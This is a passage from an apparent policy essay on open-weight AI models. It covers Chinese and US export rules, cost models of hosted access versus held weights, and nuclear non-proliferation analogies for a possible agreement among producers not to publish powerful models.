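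How much the draft slows publication depends on how quickly the automatic licence lets exporters proceed in practice. The ministry says exporters in these cases will be able to proceed as soon as they report. But Shivam cites Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who said the practical meaning was still unclear and that compliance could delay or prevent deals with global cloud providers.

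The ordinary procedure would be much slower. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) describes two stages. Local authorities have 30 working days to decide whether the exporter may begin serious negotiations, and after the parties sign a contract, the ministry has 15 working days to decide on a licence. The two stages could take up to nine weeks, not counting the negotiations. Adding nine weeks to the 93-day lag that Raschka measured on 3 December would put the best open-weight model about five months behind. The procedure also assumes a foreign buyer and a contract, which a public release doesn't have.

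Models with strong cyber skills are a harder case. Easier licensing applies only to restricted technologies, so a developer could not use it to publish anything covered by the ban on malicious-code generation. The ban covers technology that meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). It is uncertain whether officials would apply it to a general-purpose model that can build exploits. If they did, Beijing would be blocking the open releases that most worry the designers of a hosted-access regime, although GLM-5.3 is already public.

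### What has happened since October

One part of Announcement 48 took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register any export of the listed technologies beforehand, and must also register exports already under way. They must report the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price, but registration does not require approval. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that required registration while still a draft, and thinks Beijing wants better information before it decides what to license.

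The announcement's list of exports that companies must register includes licensing Chinese technology for use abroad. The list does not mention open-sourcing, but an open licence allows anyone, including people abroad, to use the technology. The registration form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk reads as a possible reference to open releases.

Companies appear to have registered such releases. On 22 October, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). The account also quoted two lawyers who said the draft had changed in response to companies' concerns. State media had an interest in calming the industry, but it is easy to check whether the open releases happened.

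Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro on 4 November is better evidence. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the proposed size limit, and Moonshot published it 19 days after the announcement. The draft did not stop the release of the year's strongest open-weight model. But it gave companies a reason to publish quickly, since weights released before the final rules would already be public. Releases might therefore slow in the spring after a busy autumn.

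Comments closed on 15 November, and the rules still seem to have been a draft at the start of December. On 20 November, Akin wrote that it was unsettled which technologies the rules cover and which activities companies must register. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer called the announcement a consultation draft in an article posted on 3 December, though parts of the article may date from before the comment deadline. The registration duty has no fixed end date and continues until Beijing finishes the catalogue.

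### How far Beijing supports openness

China's draft export controls are consistent with Xi's support for open source as long as automatic licences work as the ministry describes. In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry says easier licensing is meant to support open-source innovation, and that the controls are needed because non-state actors could use AI to attack critical systems.

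But the same licensing system would let officials restrict open-weight releases quickly. They could narrow the conditions for automatic approval or move a technology from the restricted list to the prohibited one. ChinaTalk notes that recent additions to the catalogue mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, where China's dominance gives it leverage over other countries. Open-weight models could become another bargaining tool. A developer could not easily avoid these controls by moving abroad, because a foreign takeover of controlled technology would also require approval.

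The World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body founded in July 2026, offers China a different kind of influence. The ministry promises more help with technology exports between members when they work together on building AI capacity, sharing technology or making rules. Beijing could use this to reward membership, but only with technology it has not published, because people in non-member countries can download Kimi K3 as easily as people in member countries. To reserve its best models for members, China would have to stop publishing them.

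China gains more from having many countries build on its models than it would from a few licensing deals, at least while American companies have the best hosted models. Open releases will therefore most likely continue over the next year, with more paperwork and some delay. That could change if a Chinese laboratory took the lead, because it could then attract foreign customers without releasing the weights of its best model.

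### American pressure on Chinese models

In July 2026, the US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and two industry letters defended open weights. The restrictions could bar American companies from using or hosting the Chinese models. Zhipu, for example, could lose Amazon Web Services as a sales channel, which The Straits Times reports it uses to sell its models.

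A ban on use could discourage later releases, even though it would not remove existing weights from the internet or bind a ministry in Brazil. A developer that could no longer win American users would reach fewer people with each model it gave away, while still paying the full cost of training.

American developers also accuse Chinese ones of distillation. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. DeepSeek has denied deliberately training its R1 model on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained text from other companies' models. Outsiders would find this denial hard to test, because a model that learned from such pages can resemble one whose developer copied on purpose.

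If distillation explains much of the Chinese developers' progress, hosts could slow open releases by detecting and blocking it. Offering their best models only to vetted customers also gives others fewer chances to copy them. But the Chinese companies have also designed efficient models of their own and published many of their methods, so without distillation their open models would probably lag further behind but keep coming out.

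### The chip rule of 16 November

The Commerce Department's rule on remote computing targets training more directly. American controls already banned the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect it of also diverting chips to China.

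A Commerce Department rule now requires data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify their end users. It also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the department considers more likely than usual to pass chips to unauthorised buyers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that companies with pending sales have 90 days to get the new licences. The department issued the rule without the usual advance notice and public comment.

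The rule's limit of about 750 H100 chips per data centre would make large training runs slow. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and large runs often achieve around 40% of that. At that rate, 750 chips would need about two years to perform 2 × 10^25 operations, the size of the largest Chinese training runs. Lower precision could shorten this to about one year, still too slow for a company trying to stay no more than three months behind the frontier.

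Chinese developers can still train on chips inside China, including Chinese-made ones, and some foreign data centres may ignore the rule. How strict the rule is will also depend on diplomacy. The government issued it on the day President Trump left for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi. Trump also suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid damaging relations with China.

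The American rule makes new Chinese models harder to train, but it also gives their developers another reason to publish the weights of the models they finish. Under the Chinese draft, a Chinese company that wants to serve customers in Malaysia from a local data centre could probably get an automatic licence to put its model there, but the American rule could limit the chips available to it. If it published the weights instead, a Malaysian company could run the model for local customers without supplying computing power to a Chinese company.

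### Suppliers outside China

If Chinese companies stopped publishing, users would turn to American and European models that are currently weaker. Mistral has a good commercial reason to continue publishing, because European customers who want independence from American hosts are its natural market. It has less money than the largest American developers.

Nvidia may be the most dependable Western publisher of open-weight models, since free models help it sell hardware. Shivam reports that in March 2026 Nvidia announced the Nemotron Coalition, in which Mistral, Perplexity, Sarvam, Thinking Machines Lab and others share research, data and computing power to build open frontier models. If the coalition succeeds, it could spread the cost of a large training run among companies that each profit from the result in a different way. So far the coalition has not displaced the Chinese leaders.

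OpenAI has shown with gpt-oss-120b that a company selling closed models can also publish open ones. But it earns its money from hosted models, so it has little reason to publish anything strong enough to replace them. Its open releases are more likely to help users with routine work than to close the gap between open models and frontier ones.

The lead among open-weight developers can change quickly. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the closed frontier in the summer of 2024, but two years later the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. Relying on one company to keep releasing open-weight models is therefore risky, even if they remain available from others.

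The US government is also promoting a rival offer. It has approved 33 groups of companies to sell foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. The groups get priority for export licences and help with federal financing. These packages could make American models easier to buy, but do not require anyone to publish weights.

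If Chinese releases ended, Western developers could still retrain Kimi K3.1 Pro, study its design or use it to produce training data, subject to its licence. The last strong release would therefore be a starting point for new open models. How fast those models improved would depend on who was willing to pay for the training.

### What a user would choose if releases stopped

For the invented cyber agency discussed earlier, the hosted model's extra value, V, was $10 million a year and the loss in a cut-off, L, was $20 million. If the best open-weight model is six months behind when open releases stop, and each further month of lag adds as much to V as each of the first six did, V doubles to $20 million a year after six months and reaches $30 million after a year.

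The agency also has more to lose from a cut-off as it comes to rely on better work. If the rest of the loss stays at 10 million, then L = V + 10. With the agency's other costs unchanged, it rents as long as

V > 2.5 + q(V + 10)

where q is the yearly chance of a cut-off.

| Time since open releases stopped | V | L | Agency stops renting when q exceeds | Gain from renting when q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
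| None | 10 | 20 | 0.38 | 5.5 |
| 6 months | 20 | 30 | 0.58 | 14.5 |
| 12 months | 30 | 40 | 0.69 | 23.5 |

After a year without new open models, the agency would tolerate a host that was more likely than not to cut it off. The host could also raise its price. At q = 0.1, the most the agency would pay rises over that year from $9.5 million to $27.5 million annually. Regular open releases protect customers from this even if they never download a model, because the host knows that they could.

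Delaying releases would have a much smaller effect than stopping them completely. If ordinary licensing delayed every Chinese release by nine weeks, the lag would settle at about eight months and V at about 13.5 million. The agency would then stop renting at q = 0.47. Its choice would shift somewhat towards the host and then stay there, whereas it would keep shifting if releases stopped completely.

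Little would change in either case for the ministry that translates documents. Even if V doubled from 0.5 million to 1 million, renting would still cost the equivalent of 2.25 million, including the larger loss in a cut-off, so the ministry would keep using its old model.

The copies people have already downloaded would also keep their value as a fallback. If a stored model saves the agency 12 million in a cut-off today, it can save about as much a year later, because it can still do the same work. But if the agency's loss from a cut-off has doubled by then, those savings would cover only 30% of it instead of 60%. Defensive work may be an exception, since an unchanged model becomes less useful if attackers get better tools elsewhere.

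Users can also retrain a model they have downloaded on new data, connect it to a search engine to keep its information current, and run it on cheaper hardware as prices fall. Neither the Chinese nor the US government can delete downloaded copies, and Shivam notes that the Chinese draft does not by itself require anyone to stop using them. An attacker who had saved GLM-5.3 could therefore keep using it even if open releases ended.

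## How a hosted offer could be made good enough to win users and restraint

A host can win customers by making its service better, cheaper or more dependable. To win restraint, meaning a promise not to hold capable weights, it has to reserve the benefit for customers who make that promise, or make the promise easier to keep. A discount for every customer gives them no reason to delete a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

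### The price of a promise

The invented cyber agency's open-weight fallback costs $1 million a year and reduces the loss in a cut-off from $20 million to $8 million. If q is the yearly chance of a cut-off, promising to give up the fallback costs the agency, in millions of dollars a year,

12q − 1

The promise costs $2.6 million a year at q = 0.3 and $0.2 million at q = 0.1. Below about q = 0.083 it costs nothing, because the agency would not have paid for a fallback anyway.

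This formula does not include the hosted model's extra value (V) or its price (P), because an agency that rents gets the same V and pays the same P with or without a fallback. Better models and lower prices can therefore persuade an agency to rent, but they don't change what it would want in return for the promise. They can still be offered in return for the promise if only agencies that make it can have them. At q = 0.3, a discount of slightly more than $2.6 million, limited in this way, would be enough.

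| Lever | Term of the user's choice | Effect on a promise not to hold weights |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier access to stronger models | Raises V | Can pay for the promise, if reserved for those who make it |
| Subsidised prices | Lowers P | Can pay for the promise, on the same condition |
| Notice and limits on cut-off | Lowers q and the loss L | Makes the promise cheaper to keep |
| Fewer refusals for vetted defenders | Lowers M, the cost of monitoring and refusals | Can pay for it, but defenders have good reasons to hold weights |
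| Chips, support and local adaptation | Raises V, though chips also lower C, the cost of running a held model | Can make the promise easier to break |

### Earlier access and lower prices

If a six-month lead is worth $10 million a year to the agency, giving it each new model two months earlier adds about $3.3 million. The agency would then lose more from a cut-off, but it would keep renting until q reached about 0.46, up from 0.375.

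Early access suits a conditional offer because the host can withhold the next model from a customer that breaks its promise. Project Glasswing already gives selected organisations a restricted model if they meet security requirements, and Anthropic could add a requirement about releasing weights. The offer stops being an incentive whenever an open-weight model catches up with the hosted one.

Lower prices matter more to users who do routine work. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, described price as China's most direct route to success abroad. It reported that Chinese cloud companies in Southeast Asia typically charge 20% to 40% less than American ones, and it recommended cheaper American loans for data centres in important emerging markets.

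The hypothetical ministry that translates documents would need a subsidy of more than $1.7 million a year to prefer the host. It could then take the subsidy and keep its old model on a disk. Even if it deleted the model, the subsidy would have improved safety very little, because hosted-access regimes aren't meant to keep translation software scarce. A host that wants restraint should spend its money on users who might otherwise hold models capable of serious harm.

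### Rarer and slower cut-offs

A guarantee of service lowers both q and L. Suppose 90 days' notice gives the agency time for an orderly move, so that a cut-off costs it $12 million without a fallback and $5 million with one. The price of the promise, in millions of dollars, then falls to 7q − 1. At q = 0.3, that is $1.1 million instead of $2.6 million.

The host alone cannot guarantee access. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers had no contractual remedy when a US licensing order in June 2026 led Anthropic to disable two models for everyone. They recommend that dependent states negotiate guarantees of access. Such a guarantee would be worth little unless it bound the government that has power over the host, for example through a treaty.

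The offer would also have to leave the host free to stop an attacker at once. One solution is to let the host suspend an account immediately on evidence of misuse, but require a government that wants to withdraw a model from an entire country to give notice and defend its reasons before an outside panel. If the model itself proved dangerous, the host could switch customers to an earlier one instead of leaving them without a model.

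A later government might break the guarantee, and foreign buyers know this. Even before the June order, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) advised American allies to be careful about relying for their security on technology they do not control, because US policy was unpredictable. Buyers would believe a guarantee only after the government had kept it when tempted to break it.

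### Better terms for defenders

Vetting security teams in advance lets a host answer more of their requests. If that cut the cyber agency's M from $2 million to $1 million, renting would be worth $1 million more to it each year. The host already has to find out who these customers are and how they protect their systems, so asking which weights they hold would add little work.

But security teams are the customers least able to give up open-weight models. Hugging Face needed a downloaded model in July 2026, when hosted models refused its requests. Security teams also need to study the open-weight models that attackers use. Banning customers from keeping these models would turn away those who could do the most good with a hosted model, or lead them to hide the ones they have.

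A narrower promise would suit security teams better. They could agree not to publish versions of a model with the safeguards removed or with stronger attack skills. Most teams would lose nothing by agreeing to this, and other people could see if a team broke the promise.

### Bundles with chips, support and local adaptation

The Carnegie Endowment advises the United States to combine data centres with practical help, such as software for a country's health service. Language support also matters, and Alibaba's Qwen3 reportedly supports 119 languages and dialects, against 12 for Meta's Llama 4. Carnegie doubts that the models' abilities differ that much, but takes the claim as a sign that Chinese companies are paying attention to these markets. A host could compete by letting customers adapt its model on the server, although a team like SEA-LION's, which wants to publish the adapted model,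 would still need the weights.

Giving users chips can weaken their reason to rent from the host. Most of the cyber agency's cost of running its own model is the $2.2 million a year for 64 accelerators. If a subsidised package gave it those accelerators, its gain from renting at q = 0.1 would fall from $5.5 million to $3.3 million. The agency could also use them to run Kimi K3.1 Pro instead of an approved model.

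The host can avoid this by owning and operating the machines itself. Carnegie prefers cloud services partly because the United States can restrict them when it needs to. For a buyer, that means a higher risk of losing access, which raises the price of the promise.

### What an inspector could check

Nobody can prove that a government has no copy of a file. The weights of K3.1 Pro take up about 1.56 terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive. A copy gives off no radiation and needs no special building.

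Running the model for a whole ministry is harder to hide than a copy of it, because it takes many accelerators, a steady supply of power, and engineers. A promise not to run certain models in declared data centres would therefore be easier to check than a promise not to possess them. Inspectors could examine the machines, or the host could operate them and record which weights they load. But a customer with a hidden copy and access to enough machines could still restart within days.

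Customers' promises can limit what their own governments do with open weights, and they might reduce developers' reasons to publish. But even if a customer keeps its promise perfectly, the published weights remain available for anyone else to download, including criminals.

### What the American programme offers

The American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department now calls the American SI (super intelligence) Exports Program, is the largest government effort to sell such packages. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), an Indian news agency report, says that companies submitted 78 applications, three times what officials expected, and that officials worried about having too few staff.

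On 16 November 2026, the department chose the first 33 groups of companies, and American diplomats will present their packages to foreign buyers as a menu. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the software company Salesforce is selling AI agents that run in its own cloud, on its own and other companies' models. A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies apply for a single deal without offering a complete package.

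The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the rules. Approval can bring diplomatic support, faster licensing and help with finance, which mainly lower P and save time. The rules are explicit that approval guarantees neither an export licence nor financing, so it does little to lower q.

The eligibility rules apply to sellers. They exclude open-weight models from Chinese developers but permit others, even foreign ones, if a qualifying American company deploys and supports them. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the models for a package sold in its home country. A buyer could therefore receive weights through the programme. The rules do not require buyers to promise that they won't use Chinese weights on other machines.

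This makes sense for a programme whose stated purpose is to keep America's lead and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from America's adversaries. A sale to a country that would otherwise have chosen a Chinese supplier counts as a success, even if the buyer also downloads Kimi. The programme competes for customers but does not try to obtain restraint about weights in return.

Carnegie would ask for more in return: cooperation on export controls, security standards for data centres, and the removal of Chinese networking equipment from sensitive systems. Officials can check at least the last two through site visits. Carnegie also warns against demanding exclusive loyalty. Larger countries such as Indonesia and Brazil want to deal with both the United States and China, so a United States that insisted on exclusivity might have to settle for partners such as Costa Rica and Uruguay.

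### Terms for partners and for the Emirates

The trusted-partner exemption of June 2026 went to approved US organisations, so it gave allied governments little to rely on. Woodward and Rogoyski expect such exemptions to become a bargaining tool, with access depending on security commitments, purchases from approved suppliers or limits on Chinese technology.

*State Department Launches AI Export 'Concierge' Pilot for Pax Silica Partners* (Edwards, 2026) describes a service through which about 270 diplomatic posts can advise allies on buying American AI products. The service is for members of Pax Silica, an American-led group for secure technology supply chains that includes Japan, South Korea, Australia and Qatar. But membership evidently doesn't protect a country from new restrictions. In November the Commerce Department put Singapore, another member, on a list of five countries that need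 licences for advanced chips.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) made a more definite bargain. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, and secured a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. This shows that a rich state will give up some of its freedom for the best technology. However, none of the conditions they mention concerns model weights, and the UAE publishes its own open-weight model family, Falcon.

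The UAE gave up much more in a 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States. It promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel, the two processes that can produce material for a bomb, and in return gained access to American nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can check for breaches, and the UAE can buy its fuel from several countries. The UAE had no enrichment industry to close, and no rival supplier was offering enrichment plants for free.

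### Nuclear technology in exchange for promises

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology under international supervision. Through the resulting programme, Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries in exchange for promises to use them peacefully.

India's nuclear test in May 1974 showed the weakness of a promise of peaceful use without inspections. Canada had given India a research reactor, and the United States had supplied heavy water for the reactor, on the understanding that India would use them only for peaceful purposes. India made the plutonium for the device in that reactor and described the test as peaceful.

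The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, sets more exact terms. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept IAEA inspections, and the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), an article in *International Security*, argues that a civil programme makes secret weapons work easier to detect and gives a state more to lose from sanctions. This added exposure to sanctions lasts only as long as the state needs its suppliers.

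Competition among suppliers gave Brazil an alternative to the United States. Brazil had ordered its first power reactor from the American company Westinghouse, but in 1974 the US government, short of enrichment capacity, stopped accepting new fuel orders and made its commitments for Brazil's next reactors conditional. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, along with the enrichment and reprocessing technology that the United States would not supply.

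An unreliable supplier had pushed Brazil towards a rival, West Germany, whose terms were looser. West Germany required inspections of what it sold, but Brazil later built a separate enrichment programme outside them. Most of the German reactors never came into operation.

The main exporters had begun to coordinate by then, largely in response to India's test. They met in London in 1975 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Guidelines published in 1978 required inspections of listed exports and restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. West Germany kept its contract with Brazil but announced in 1977 that it would approve no further exports of reprocessing plants. In 1992 the group agreed to supply only states that accept inspections of all their nuclear material. In 2008 it exempted India from this rule at the urging of the United States, which wanted closer relations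 and nuclear trade with India.

### Gheorghe's argument about suppliers

The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe centres a theory of nuclear proliferation on this rivalry in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019). Gheorghe argues that fewer countries can get what they need for a weapons programme when suppliers form a cartel. Without one, each additional supplier intensifies competition for sales, and buyers can play suppliers off against each other to obtain technology on weaker conditions. Some buyers go on to build weapons, while others become "hedgers", which have the means to build them later.

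Great powers try to stop this by limiting transfers and attaching safeguards. Whether they succeed depends on how power is distributed among states and how intensely the great powers compete. Gheorghe uses the theory to explain why only nine states have nuclear weapons, although some analysts had predicted 25 or more.

*Market of Doom*, a later book by Gheorghe, divides the history into a competitive market until 1974, a regulated one from 1975 to 1990, and a tightly controlled one from 1991 to 2014. China, India and Israel benefited from the first period, while Brazil and Iraq came too late and faced suppliers who were acting together. The German deal fits the theory because Brazil got an offer that the United States had refused to make, and pressure from the other suppliers then helped prevent similar sales.

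Supply only partly explains why some states don't build nuclear weapons. Japan and West Germany had the industry to build them but did not, partly because the United States had promised to defend them. Generous terms for hosted AI have a similarly limited effect, because a state that distrusts the host may still want its own weights, and a state that feels secure may not want them in any case.

Early (2020), reviewing Gheorghe's 2019 article in *Article Review 136*, notes her prediction that supply-side risk will be greatest in a world with several competing great powers. The AI market of late 2026 looks much like the one she warns about. The United States and China are rivals, several companies in each country want foreign customers, and no cartel sets conditions. A buyer in Jakarta that dislikes an American company's condition can ask a Chinese company for a better offer, or download a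 model without asking anyone.

### Fuel runs out, but weights do not

A large power reactor uses about 20 to 25 tonnes of enriched uranium a year. Its operator has to buy more regularly, and each purchase gives the supplier another chance to insist on its conditions. Hosted access works in much the same way, because the customer needs the host's servers every day. Downloaded weights are more like an enrichment plant that never wears out and that anyone can copy for almost nothing.

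This makes one uncooperative supplier far more damaging in AI. West Germany's sale helped one country, and delivering it would have taken years and thousands of engineers, which gave the United States time to object. France cancelled a similar sale to Pakistan in 1978 after American pressure. A company that publishes weights supplies every country at once, and within a few hours it is too late to stop the delivery.

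The buyers Gheorghe describes have to bargain with a supplier to get better terms. In AI, a published model gives buyers a better alternative even if they have never spoken to its developer. A host can enforce conditions only to the extent that its customers value the difference between its model and the best published one. That difference is the host's closest equivalent to a reactor's need for new fuel. It grows as published weights become outdated, until the next open release shrinks it again.

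### A reserve against cut-offs

The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan addresses customers' fear of losing their supply. The agency's board approved it in 2010, and donors contributed about $150 million. Since late 2019 it has held 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Ust-Kamenogorsk, about enough for one full load of a large reactor. A state can buy from it at market prices if exceptional circumstances interrupt its supply, it cannot find fuel elsewhere, and it is meeting its inspection obligations.

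No state is known to have drawn on the bank in its first years of operation. An unused reserve can still reassure people, but the bank's record gives no evidence that it has persuaded any country to forgo enrichment. Its rules let states keep the right to build enrichment plants, partly because many developing countries would have opposed a bank that took that right away.

An AI version could be a second host in a neutral country, with a protected copy of the model and enough machines to serve customers cut off for political reasons. The producer's government would have to agree in advance not to block it. Suppose this reserve reduced the cyber agency's loss in a cut-off from $20 million to $10 million. A private fallback would then save the agency only another $2 million, so the price of the promise would fall to 2q − 1 million dollars, or to nothing if q is below 0.5.

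The reserve would serve the same purpose as the fallback without giving each customer a copy of any weights. Unlike uranium, its model could serve many customers without being used up. But thieves would need to steal the weights only once, and the operator would have to keep buying machines and installing new models. The operator would also need rules for telling a political cut-off from a justified one, a distinction that the American and foreign governments might have disputed in June 2026.

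### An agreement among producers not to publish

The alternative is to deal with the few organisations that produce strong models rather than with the models' many users. Sebastian Mallaby proposes this in the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*. The United States and China would agree that powerful models should not be open and would supply AI to any country that accepted this, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows civil nuclear power. Mallaby argues that the two could impose the rule on other countries, which depend on American chips, because only China could build a rival system.

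His guest Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, agrees that powerful open models are dangerous. He says no government wants a model that makes biological weapons easy to build. But he doubts that China would have cooperated in good faith, because it sees arms control as a tactic the United States used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War. He also notes that China did not join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992.

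Mallaby and McGuire disagree most about what to offer China. Mallaby thinks that by denying China chips, the United States has lost a possible partner against proliferation. McGuire would keep the controls and negotiate anyway. He cites the quiet cooperation between Washington and Moscow, while they were opponents, on devices that prevent unauthorised people from arming a nuclear weapon. But neither side had to give up an export industry for that cooperation, whereas Chinese companies that gave up open releases would lose one of their main ways of winning foreign users.

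An agreement would be easier to monitor than customers' promises, because publication is visible and everyone would know within hours if a developer had broken the rule. Models can also be tested first, as the British and American institutes showed by assessing Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights.

Finding out who was responsible could be harder. A government that wanted the benefits of a release without the blame could let someone post the weights anonymously and call it a theft. The agreement would therefore need to set security standards for unpublished weights and hold developers responsible for leaks that better protection would have prevented.

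The parties would also have to agree on a test. A limit based on computing power would be easy to measure but would soon let dangerous models through. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months, so after two years a developer would need only an eighth as much. A limit based on capability would last longer. To measure capability, testers would have to switch off the model's safeguards and retrain it, as a skilled user could after its release.

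Any limit on cyberattack capabilities would have to be set above the level of GLM-5.3, because that model is already public and stopping the release of weaker ones would take nothing away from attackers. A limit on help with biological weapons might still come early enough to work, and it rests on the interest that McGuire thinks all governments share.

### Who would have to join, and why they might leave

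The agreement would need to include every government with a developer able to exceed the limit and willing to publish the weights. In late 2026 that means at least the United States and China, and France would soon matter because of Mistral. As training becomes cheaper, more countries would need to join.

Each new producer makes failure more likely. If each has an independent 5% chance of publishing a forbidden model in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with two producers, 26% with six and 40% with ten. The 5% is invented, and real producers would watch each other, so one defection might lead to several.

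| Producer | What it gains from publishing | What might keep it in the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| China | Foreign users and influence while American hosted models lead | Access to chips, fear of attacks on its own systems, a hosted business of its own |
| United States | More demand for Nvidia's chips, and an answer to Chinese open models | Its lead in hosted models, and fewer capable attackers |
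| France | Mistral's customers who want independence from American hosts | A limit above Mistral's current models, and a share in running the hosted service |

China would give up more than the United States at first, because American companies already earn most of their AI revenue from closed models. Beijing would probably want something in return, and chips would be the most valuable thing it could get. McGuire opposes selling them to China. As a compromise, the United States might offer hosted computing power that it could withdraw after a breach, but China would then face the same risk of being cut off that worries every other customer.

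Enforcement would be uneven too. China's draft export controls would let its government block a release through licensing. The United States has repealed its only standing control on weights, which exempted published weights anyway. McGuire warns that a law against publishing open models would raise free-speech questions in American courts. If a court allowed American companies to keep publishing, China would have little reason to stop its own.

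Each government would be most tempted to leave when it fell behind. A producer with the second-best model earns less from hosting it and can hurt the leader by giving it away. Its rivals could not undo the release, so they could only punish the producer afterwards by withholding chips or closing their markets. That threat would deter a producer that expects to need foreign chips next year much more than one that has learned to make its own.

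### What poorer states would want in return

Poorer states would lose future models they could otherwise have had for free. Most of their everyday work would be unaffected, because the agreement would still allow weaker open models. It would mainly hurt cyber defenders, researchers and local developers who need the best models or want to build on them.

Free hosted access for defenders would be affordable. At the invented agency's price of $4 million a year, subscriptions for 100 countries would total $400 million a year. That is around a tenth of what Woodward and Rogoyski say one frontier computing cluster costs, and providing the access would cost the host less than the list price. Local developers would need more than a subscription. Producers could let them adapt models on the host's servers, and could commit to publishing each restricted model once defences against its dangerous abilities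 were in place.

Money would not settle the political objection. Under the NPT, five states kept their nuclear weapons while the others promised not to acquire any, and many of them have complained ever since that the five were slow to disarm. Developing countries also resented the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a club that made rules for them. From 1980 to 1987, an IAEA committee tried and failed to agree on principles for assured nuclear supply.

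An AI agreement would start with the same inequality, since the producers would keep the weights they asked others to forgo. States such as India and Brazil would have reason to refuse unless they had a vote on when the host could cut off a country and when a restricted model could be published. The producers would find it harder to grant that vote than to give away subscriptions, because it would limit their power to coerce other countries by withholding access.
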